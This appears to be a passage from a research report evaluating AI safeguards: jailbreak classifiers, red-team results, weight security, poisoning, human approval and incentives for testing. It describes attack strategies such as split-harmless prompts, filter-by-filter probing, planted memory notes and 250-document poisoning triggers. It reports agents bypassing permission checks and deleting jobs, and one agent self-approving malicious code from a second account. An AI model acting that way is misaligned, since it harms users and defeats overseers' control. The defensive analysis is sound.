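Further attacks got past both classifiers by making the question and the answer each look harmless when read alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. To reduce computation, they then put a lighter classifier in front of it, which forwards only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations.

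The table shows how each system performed against paid attackers. A high-risk jailbreak got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks among them | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
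| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running the model. It is a large improvement on a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic.

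The evidence that it is also harder to break than its predecessors is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

The bounty produced no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty can miss a weakness that other people then find, even after more than half a million attempts.

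The size of the fall in refusal rates also depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87 per cent fall, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but from the 0.073 per cent in the table the fall is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also attack these safeguards, by agreement with the developers. Anthropic reports that both tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and that their findings helped it strengthen the safeguards. The UK institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, as ongoing work not tied to any one launch.

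These testers see far more than an outsider could. The AI Security Institute says they had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and the security news site CyberScoop reports that they also had access to classifiers and training data. In its biosecurity work with the two companies, the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

The companies have a large say in what the public learns. They take part voluntarily, and when the institute announced the collaboration, it referred readers to the companies' own posts for an account of it. A developer has an obvious reason to describe the weaknesses it fixed in more detail than the ones that remain. The institute does publish some results itself, including the time its experts needed.

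In December 2025 the UK government announced that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a fortyfold improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* specifies that this improvement applies only to certain categories of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported that his team had broken every system it tested, though the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes.

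The results from 2026 are less encouraging:

- In February the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
- For GPT-5.5, released that spring, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.
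- In May, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint from the New York Times, reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This was probably the same test.
- For GPT-5.6, released in July, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some of them within hours. This comes from a summary by the security vendor Penligent, which notes that the testers had extensive inside access.

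The figures of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 can't establish a trend either way, because they concern different models and different kinds of misuse. Safeguards against cyber misuse may also be harder to build than those against biological misuse, because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

OpenAI reports a large improvement since then, on a test of its own. It says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. The company also repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, and it says outsiders took part in the testing.

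Attackers with less skill and no inside access get very different results. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI reports trying 1,500 combinations of published techniques on each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, at a cost of over $14,200.

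GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's whole search in the same month that OpenAI released it, although it had failed every round of testing by government experts. These results are compatible because the tests used different threat models. FAR.AI calls its test a floor. It has also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers for Anthropic, so it is not fully independent of one of the developers that did best in its test.

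### What two filters add up to

Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the same attacks fool both, the pair still misses 10 per cent and the extra filter adds only cost. For cases in between, let *m* be the miss rate of each filter and ρ the correlation between their failures:

share that both miss = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

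If two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent of harmful requests get past both. Even a correlation of 0.2 lets through 2.8 per cent, nearly three times the 1 per cent that would get past independent filters.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a random sample of the prompts from their bounty. Attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against a model without refusal training and 14 per cent of the time against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

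The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed, so their failures don't completely overlap. This doesn't show that the failures are independent, which would require the output classifier to stop about three-quarters of all attacks when used alone. If it stopped nine-tenths of them, attacks that fool one classifier would tend to fool the other.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at overlap more directly, on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Scores from two language-model classifiers agreed more closely than scores from a classifier and a probe. Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly, while combining a classifier with the probe did substantially better than either alone. The researchers took a weighted average of the two scores instead of letting each filter block an answer. They chose the weights on the same attacks they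 used to evaluate the combinations, which probably inflates the results a little.

For a fixed set of attacks, the true figure is therefore between 1 and 10 per cent. Two filters of the same type, trained on the same data, probably share many of their failures. Filters that examine different things share fewer, but the probe was trained on labels from another Constitutional Classifier, so it may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

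An adaptive attacker, however, looks for the few attacks that get past every layer. All 13 high-risk jailbreaks of the older system got past both of its classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues also defeated stacked detectors. Even if the layers fail independently, an attacker whose attempts each have a 10 per cent chance of success needs only seven for an even chance of getting through. If an extra filter cuts the chance per attempt to 1 per cent, the attacker needs 69, about ten times as many.

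Layering filters helps less if the system reveals which filter blocked an attempt. An attacker facing two filters could then work on them one at a time, at an average of ten tries each, and need about 20 tries instead of 100, provided that the two methods still work when combined. Developers therefore have good reason not to tell users which filter blocked an attempt.

### The dispute over layering

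Supporters of layered safeguards can accept this arithmetic and still argue that a jailbreak is only one step towards harm. Disguising a request to get past the filters often makes the answer worse, so an attacker may be left with instructions that don't work. When Cunningham and colleagues used two attacks of this kind to disguise graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other.

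Developers can also detect repeated attempts by monitoring accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the developer closes an account after 20 attempts. The attacker then has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding with one account and an 87 per cent chance with ten, so the benefit of monitoring depends on how well the developer can link accounts that belong to one person. Anthropic says it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and update the classifiers in response, but it left them unchanged during the public challenge. The challenge results therefore provide little evidence of how monitoring and rapid repair would have helped.

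OpenAI adds that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that a safeguard can interrupt each one. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process needs a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent. But this again assumes independence, as the researchers acknowledge, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because a strategy that works at one step is likely to work at the next.

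The main objection to layering is that a good result for the whole stack can hide a weak layer. In the bounty sample, refusal training reduced the attack success rate only from 16 to 14 per cent. Someone who saw only the final rate of 0.5 per cent might credit all three layers equally, which would matter once a customer used the model without the filters. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biology experts who tested the model without the outer safeguards found that it occasionally gave potentially hazardous information.

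This is a reason to test each layer separately as well as together, and developers have begun to do so. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 deliberately leaves out the classifiers. Its later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 59 per cent, which means the outer layers would have had to deal with the remaining 41 per cent of those attacks.

Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a published proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats them. The proof still applies when a developer adds another layer, because the set remains finite. But it gives no method for finding the prompt and does not show how long the search would take. Vassilev wants developers to keep raising the cost of an attack until it exceeds what attackers can spend. If that is the goal, the most useful test results measure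 the hours and dollars needed for a successful attack. OpenAI says it spent 700,000 hours of processor time searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but that figure is informative only alongside what the search found.

### How much misuse do the safeguards prevent?

No test described here measures how well these safeguards stop real misuse. The closest figures come from live traffic, and they count what a filter flags or blocks. In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real conversations as a "shadow deployment", which normally means recording a filter's decisions without enforcing them. It flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, or 5,000 in every ten million, but the rate does not show how many of those came from people who intended harm.

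OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but concedes that they also hinder harmless users. The increase could mean that the safeguards stop many more attackers, or that they are stricter and stop more students and security staff.

Even an accurate count of blocked attackers would not measure how many attacks the safeguards prevented. Some of those attackers would have failed anyway. Others could switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which FAR.AI found it could unlock for less than $300, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Davies reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

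Constitutional Classifiers are therefore graded "independently tested". Adaptive attacks on them rarely succeeded, and those that did took considerable effort. Anthropic has field data on how often the classifiers refuse ordinary users, but not on how much harm they prevent. For weapons that could kill thousands, data on prevented harm may never exist. Attacks with these weapons are so rare that after a year without one, we couldn't tell whether the classifiers had stopped somebody or nobody had tried.

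## Which widely recommended controls have hardly been tested?

Constitutional Classifiers protect only the copies of a model that Anthropic runs. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without these filters. Guarding the weights is therefore commonly recommended, but we found no public test of whether any developer's defences would stop the kinds of thieves the developer claims they would.

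Four other kinds of control have little evidence to support them: screening training data, asking a person to approve an agent's actions, protecting an agent's memory and permissions, and organisational measures such as staff training. Their grades are minimums, because there may be published tests that would justify higher ones.

### Protecting model weights against theft

Stealing a model is much cheaper than building one. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, while someone who already has a large model's weights can run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These figures come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for AI developers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and built the levels in four steps:

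1. They defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.
2. They listed 38 ways to get at the weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these somewhere.
3. Experts estimated how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers put each protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters, then revised the lists with the experts.

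| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for access, software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, attempts to steal the developer's own weights |
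| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND's evidence is much stronger for the attacks than for the measures. Its feasibility scores show who could break into a company, generally on the assumption that the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They don't show how many attackers would fail after the company added the measures for SL3 or SL4. RAND relied on expert judgement for that, and the experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

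The experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave the servers. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the weights over the network, which gives the developer time to notice. Some considered such a limit extremely useful and thought it would reduce productivity little. Others thought it would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

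RAND was more selective than some of the catalogues and left out measures with little evidence, including the network distillation that OWASP still lists. It also says its levels are not a complete standard. The levels deserve the grade "argued" because a reader can follow the reasoning from each attack to the measures against it.

Recommendations have become more detailed since then. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models and identified 44 ways to steal them. It too was based on expert opinion and published literature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for the top level, a level that RAND considered impossible to reach in 2024.

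Developers' claims about their own security are hard to compare with these levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced that the company had implemented its ASL-3 security standard, which covers the theft of weights. That same month, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". Its February 2026 risk report defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access (the same report lists ten controls, including a second employee's approval for access to weights). The standard therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal a model, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the two can't be treated as equivalent despite the shared number.

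ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's account of the next report, adds that state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws are also outside the standard. Anthropic says that no leading developer can currently stop them. It also attached caveats to six of its ten controls but redacted them, so outsiders can't tell which six are weaker than they sound.

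Google DeepMind's policy recommends protection roughly equal to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. The blog ailabwatch objects that the policy gives no details and no way to hold the company to it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, but said nobody had stated this publicly.

Outside reviewers have examined other parts of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research, and METR saw unpublished evidence for the review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. Anthropic's policy has previously called for regular independent testing by expert red-teamers, so private results may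 exist. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' security claims. Until someone publishes a test, the design can keep its grade of "argued", but each developer's installation should be marked "unchecked".

A developer could do much of this testing without hiring a state's hackers. It could create a dummy file as large as the real weights, protect it the same way, and challenge an outside team to get it out. To save the team months of searching for a way in, the developer could give them an ordinary employee's account, and later an administrator's. The test would measure how much of the file got out and how long the developer took to notice. RAND already recommends such attempts at SL4, so a developer that claims this level should have results to publish, perhaps without the details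 that would help a thief.

### Screening training data for poison

RAND points out that developers often collect training data from public sources they don't control. An attacker can publish documents that train a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. For example, the email assistant might work normally until an invoice contains an odd reference number, and then approve any request in that invoice.

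Bengio and colleagues report 2025 research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger, and note that poisoning seems to need few resources whatever the size of the model. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 is one in every four million.

The obvious remedy is to screen the data before training. Bengio and colleagues count data curation among the techniques that improved in 2025, but mostly discuss it as a way to remove dangerous knowledge. They report that it seems to prevent complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, better than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. They add that developers can hardly be sure of removing every harmful document from large training datasets.

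This matters more for poison than for dangerous knowledge. A model that has read a few stray pages on weapons may still be unable to help anyone build one, but a few hundred stray pages of poison may be all the attacker needs. The attacker can also allow for losses. If the filter removes a share *s* of the poisoned documents, the number an attacker must plant for 250 to survive is

250 / (1 − s)

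A filter that catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 2,500, and one that catches 99 per cent raises it to 25,000. That may stop someone who edits web pages by hand, but probably not someone who owns a large website and can generate text automatically. Some triggers may also need fewer than 250 documents.

Screening has one advantage over filtering email, because false alarms do less harm. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of a billion documents flags a million harmless ones. That is too many to review, but the developer could discard them all and lose only a thousandth of its data. The developer can therefore use a much stricter filter than the accounts department can for its email, provided that the discarded documents aren't the only ones on some useful subject.

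The 250-document result comes from a test of the attack, so it does not show how many of those documents a good filter would have caught. The argument for screening is clear, so screening deserves at least "argued". To raise the grade, an outside team that knows how the filter works could write several hundred poisoned documents in varied styles and hide them in a copy of the training data. The developer would run its filter, and the team would count how many poisoned documents survived and how many harmless ones were lost. They could then train a small model on the remaining data and try the trigger. If the attack really depends so little on model size, a small model should be a reasonable stand-in for a large one.

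### Human approval of an agent's actions

Meta's Rule of Two, which OWASP's guide repeats, calls for human supervision of agents like the email assistant, and the accounts department has the employee approve every message. The argument for approval is that the employee knows things the assistant doesn't, such as that the company's auditor has not changed address. But approval works only if nobody can bypass it, and if the employee sees what will really happen and is still paying attention.

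Two incidents from 2026 illustrate the first condition. At Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused it to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the company discovered these agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

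The other incident occurred during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access and removed their normal safeguards. In ten of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real targets. One offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It then approved the change from a second account it also controlled, which shows that an approval rule that counts accounts won't stop an agent that can open another one.

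Even a careful employee can end up approving the wrong thing if an agent's plan changes after approval. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks and found that none tests whether an agent has to ask for approval again when its plan changes.

Attention is harder to reason about. If the employee reviews 40 drafts a day and only one a month is malicious, they may well start skimming, as they might with a quarantine full of harmless mail. How much this matters depends partly on what happens after the employee rejects a draft. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of malicious drafts, and an attacker gets the assistant to write seven. If the employee just deletes the ones they catch, the chance that at least one gets through is about 52 per cent. If the first rejection leads someone to investigate and block the attacker, the chance is 10 per cent, because the attack works only if the employee misses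 the first draft. If fatigue reduces the catch rate to 50 per cent, the chances rise to 99 and 50 per cent.

Requiring an employee to approve drafts may limit repeated attacks better than a filter that quarantines messages without telling anyone, but only while the employee remains alert. This reasoning supports a grade of at least "argued", but a company can't use it to determine what share of malicious drafts its own staff catch.

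A company could test in a few weeks whether people catch fewer harmful drafts after reviewing many others. With its staff's agreement, it could add one harmless draft that looks harmful to each person's queue, near the start of the day for some and after the fortieth draft for others. If the true catch rate fell from 90 to 70 per cent, about 60 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The company should also record how many genuine drafts people reject, since someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Staff who know about the test may be more careful than usual, so the catch rate in normal work is probably lower than the test result.

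### Stored memory and permissions already granted

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so an attack can take effect long after the agent reads the malicious text. Suppose an attacker hides a line in an invoice instructing the email assistant to remember that Harlow Supplies has a new bank account. The assistant saves the note and does nothing else. The employee deletes the invoice and, three weeks later, asks the assistant to pay Harlow. The request is genuine and the malicious email is gone, so there is no obvious sign of an attack for the filter to detect or the employee to notice.

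Chen and colleagues recommend recording where each action and stored note came from, so that an operator who discovers a bad source can isolate it and everything that depends on it. This extends CaMeL's data labels, which protect the payment only if the stored note keeps its "outside sender" label. Chen and colleagues also recommend giving an agent narrow permissions that expire and that an operator can withdraw.

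None of the 12 defences Chen and colleagues compared explicitly protects stored memory, although researchers had already demonstrated attacks on it. One of the ten benchmarks includes such attacks, but it measures only whether they succeed, not how long a false note keeps affecting later sessions. Their search ended in March 2026, so newer work may have filled some of these gaps. The argument for tracking sources is sound enough for a grade of at least "argued".

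Withdrawing permissions is routine in ordinary security, and a recent incident gives some idea of how much it helps. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including the advanced Mythos Preview. They did not obtain any weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and, according to ai.rud.is, contained it within 90 minutes. But the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nearly all of that exposure came before Anthropic knew about it, so even instant revocation would have shortened it very little.

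Agents may make access harder to revoke. An agent can start other agents, schedule tasks or save a copy of a key, and each of these may keep working after the operator withdraws the original permission.

Both controls are cheap to test:

- **Memory.** Testers plant a false bank account through an email, delete the email, and ask for a payment in each of the next 20 sessions. They repeat this with the protection switched off, and also check how many genuine notes the protection deletes.
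- **Revocation.** Testers have an agent start several others that each try a harmless action every second, then withdraw the permission. The time of the last successful action shows how long the withdrawal took to reach them all.

### Training, inventories, plans and red teams

Many of the measures in RAND's levels concern people and procedures. SL1 calls for basic security training and the ability to respond to incidents. SL2 adds regular training, drills and outside reviews, and SL3 adds an elite external red team with access to designs and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give another reason to train staff: researchers can leak a valuable technique in casual conversation or at a conference, where technical controls are little help.

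*Staff training* has some support from Marsh's comparison of insurance claims, which justifies a grade of "argued" for AI. A company could randomly assign half its staff to a lesson on prompt injection, then compare how many in each half notice planted drafts three months later. The approval test could also serve as this test.

*AI inventories* list the AI systems an organisation uses and the ways people can reach them. An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen when a risk assessment misses one of those routes. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside workers rated Anthropic's models on platforms that ran without the filters that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic admitted, according to The Next Web, that its February report "did not consider our human feedback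 platforms as a risk surface". It later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

A complete inventory would have listed those platforms, but someone would still have had to check that their filters were on, so inventories also get "argued". Their completeness is easy to estimate. Suppose the official list has 60 systems, and a separate team working from network records and invoices finds 50, of which 40 are on the official list. The official list contains 80 per cent of what the team found, so if the two searches were independent, the true total is about 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75. This estimate checks how well the inventory was implemented, not whether it improves security, since a complete list does not by itself stop an attack.

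*Incident plans* set out who does what after a breach. They help mostly by speeding up the response, and a company can measure this by giving the same simulated breach to several teams, some with the plan and some without. Anthropic responded quickly to a real incident, in 90 minutes, but nobody knows how long the same staff would have taken without a plan. The grade is "argued".

*Red-teaming* looks for weaknesses, so it protects a system only if someone fixes them. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. ai.rud.is reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic has fixed some of them. This is good evidence that a capable outsider finds things the company has missed. To measure how much a red team misses, a company could plant ten known flaws before the exercise and count how many the team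 reports. A second team could attack after the repairs to see whether an attack now takes longer. Without such a comparison, the claim that red-teaming reduces successful attacks is "argued".

### Cheap tests and tests that may never happen

Most of these tests need a few weeks and a modest budget, but each leaves a larger claim unsettled.

| Control | Grade | What a cheap test could measure | What would remain unknown |
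|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Argued; no public test was found | Whether skilled testers with an insider's account can remove a decoy | Whether it stops a state's best operation |
| Data screening | At least argued | Share of planted documents that survive | Whether an unknown attacker has already poisoned the real data |
| Human approval | At least argued | Catch rate for planted drafts, early and late in the day | Losses prevented over years of use |
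| Memory and revocation | At least argued | How long a false note or withdrawn permission keeps working | How often real attackers use these routes |
| Training, inventories, plans, red teams | At least argued | Catch rates, completeness, response times, planted flaws found | Whether organisations that adopt them suffer fewer incidents |

Outcome data are slow to collect because incidents are uncommon. If 10 per cent of companies had a serious AI incident each year and training reduced this to 8 per cent, a randomised trial would need about 3,200 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. Insurers could perhaps recruit that many from among their customers.

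Even decades of data might not show whether controls on model weights prevent theft. RAND knew of only one or two cases in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly, and it notes that the most advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years. A developer that knows of no thefts may be secure or may have missed one. Few private testers have as large a stock of unknown software flaws as a state does, and a state that tested a developer's defences would probably keep its methods secret.

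It still makes sense to run the cheap tests first, because failing one can settle the larger question. If a hired team gets a decoy out in a weekend with an ordinary employee's account, the developer knows the real weights are at risk without having to test against an attacker as capable as a foreign intelligence service.

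## Why do so many controls remain untested, and do audits fill the gap?

A company could test some controls within weeks and on a modest budget, for example by planting a few malicious drafts or timing how long a withdrawn permission keeps working. Cost alone can't explain why so few such tests are published. Some people who want to test a control don't have access to it, and some who could test it have little to gain from the results. Companies can buy certificates and audits instead, and several new laws encourage or require them. Certificates and audits provide some information about a control, but they usually don't show that it stops attacks.

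### Many controls, few attacks

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the published code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source AI agent projects on GitHub. It included only projects with at least 100 stars by May 2026.

Controls were common, but tests that attack the agent were much rarer. Of the 156 projects whose agents can affect outside services, 143 had some form of approval or authorisation. Of the 153 whose agents can reach files, 107 had a sandbox or similar isolation.

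| What the project's tests cover | Projects, out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software faults | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security boundaries, such as whether a browser agent can open a forbidden site | 95 (60.5%) |
| The agent's choices over one or more steps, including some red-team scenarios | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

Dai and colleagues found prompt-injection or adversarial tests in 8 of the 157 projects, so 149 (94.9 per cent) had none. They also report that 97.8 per cent of "affected projects" lack such tests, but they don't say how many projects were affected. That figure fits the 45 projects in which they found a route from untrusted text, such as a web page, to a later action by the agent, because 44 out of 45 is 97.8 per cent.

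Even the count of eight may be too high. In one of them, oh-my-claudecode, the tests described in the study check that the program assembles each prompt in the right order and rejects file paths with suspicious characters. The program can pass these tests without anyone sending the model a malicious instruction, so they are closer to implementation checks.

The count could also be too low, because it covers only what developers put in a public repository, and some may test attacks on their agents in private. But private tests do not help someone deciding whether to use one of these projects. The researchers used language models to help find the relevant files, and did not measure how often two reviewers would have classified a project the same way. The sample also has more coding and browser agents than a random one would.

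Dai and colleagues recommend that developers write a test for each powerful action that fails if someone removes the control. At the company with the email assistant, the test could have the assistant draft a message to an outside address, and it would fail if the message were sent without approval. This would catch an update that quietly disabled the approval step, but it wouldn't show whether the employee reads the drafts.

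### Access, permission and cost

Outsiders cannot test a control without access to it. For example, only the company can let someone plant drafts in its approval queue, and only the developer can let someone try to steal a decoy model. Anyone can type an attack into a public chatbot, but doing so may break the terms of service, and the developer can close the account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers give researchers who act in good faith a legal promise not to sue them and a technical promise not to close their accounts. Some companies already invited researchers to apply to test models before release, or gave them free use of a model. The paper calls these useful first steps but says they leave the company in control of the research. It also cites the Hacking Policy Council, which in 2023 asked governments to clarify and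 extend legal protection for independent red-teaming. Developers may have changed their terms since 2024.

Lack of access doesn't explain every gap. Anyone can download the detector PIGuard or the open-source agent projects. Several teams have attacked PIGuard, but almost none of the agent projects comes with a test for prompt injection.

Skilled attackers are expensive. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, ten testers who spend 40 hours each on the email filter would cost $60,000. If the vendor released a new version every month, testing each one would cost $720,000 a year.

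Automated attackers can be expensive too. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports, citing Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, that METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the access for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR was investigating an incident, not testing a control, but a large test with AI agents would need the same kind of resources. Few non-profits can pay that much, and one that accepts free access from a developer depends on the developer to keep providing it.

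Smaller tests cost far less. FAR.AI's unsuccessful search for a universal jailbreak cost a little over $14,200 per model, and an agent's developer can try published attacks for less than that. The price of experts therefore explains why thorough human tests are rare, but it doesn't adequately explain why a control would never be tested against any attack.

### Changing models and missing incidents

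Bengio and colleagues say that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. They attribute these gaps partly to the pace of AI development, which makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions and collect data systematically. Nasr and colleagues included GPT-5 Mini among the models in their retest, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by the time they presented it.

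Buyers can still treat an old result as a warning about a similar product, and a team that keeps its attack program can run it again after each release. Approval steps and rate limits change much less than models do, so the pace of development can't be the main reason nobody has tested them with attacks.

Evidence from real use is scarce for a different reason. Researchers need a fairly complete record of incidents to measure whether a control prevents them, but Garraghan found very few real attacks on AI systems in production. Companies have little to gain from disclosing incidents such as the loss of payment records to a prompt injection.

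When companies under-report incidents, field tests need to be larger and their results are less reliable. If companies reported only half of their incidents, the staff training trial outlined earlier would need about 6,700 companies in each group instead of 3,200. If training also made staff better at noticing incidents, the trained companies might report more of them and appear less secure than they are.

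New reporting laws will fill only part of this gap. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers would therefore not normally have to report a theft that hurt nobody, although researchers would need to count such thefts to judge whether weight security works. The act also exempts the reports from public-records requests, but from 2029 the state will publish anonymised and aggregated information about them each year.

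### Little reward for finding out

Researchers who propose a defence get a named contribution that others may cite, while those who confirm that an old defence still works help users but have nothing new to show. This may be why the papers that Chen and colleagues collected include four times as many proposed defences as audits, although we can't infer motives from these counts. A retest that defeats a dozen defences at once is easier to publish, as Nasr and colleagues showed. Careful confirmations and tests of unglamorous controls, such as inventories, are probably the scarcest.

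Vendors also have little incentive to test their products. If buyers cannot tell a tested filter from an untested one, they will pay the same for both, so a vendor who spends $60,000 on skilled attackers cannot recover the money through a higher price. The vendor also risks learning that 90 per cent of the attacks succeed. Economists have long described the same problem in the used-car market, where honest sellers cannot get a fair price because buyers cannot check their claims.

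Many buyers and regulators accept documents instead of test results. A security officer who needs something to show an insurer or auditor can use a signed, dated certificate, whereas a test report may contain an awkward number that someone has to explain. A control can also look established because several frameworks recommend it, even if their writers copied it from one another. Developers have been producing more documents too. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 AI companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks describe the tests and protective measures that a company *intends* to carry out.

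### A testing laboratory and its supporters

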